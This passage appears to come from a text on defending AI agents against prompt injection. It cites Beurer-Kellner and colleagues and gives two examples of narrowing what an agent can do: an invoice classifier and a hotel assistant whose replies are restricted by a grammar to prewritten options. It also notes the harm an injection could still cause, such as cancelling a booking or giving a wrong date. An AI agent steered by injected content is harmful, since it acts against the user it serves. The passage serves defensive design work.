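Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can be reliably secure, so they recommend agents that do less. In one example, an agent collects the month's invoices for the accounting department. A separate model reads each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can still get a malicious file included in the collection, but could do the same with a fake invoice.

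The developer of the hotel assistant could narrow replies in the same way:

```
reply → "I will arrive on " date "."
      | "Please cancel my booking."
      | "I will reply to you later."
```

An injection can now influence which prewritten reply the assistant sends, but it can't add its own text. The second reply could still do damage by cancelling the booking, so the developer might leave cancellations to the user. The worst remaining outcome would then be a wrong arrival date. If the hotel asks whether its guest is allergic to feathers, the assistant can only say that an answer will follow, and the user has to write that answer.
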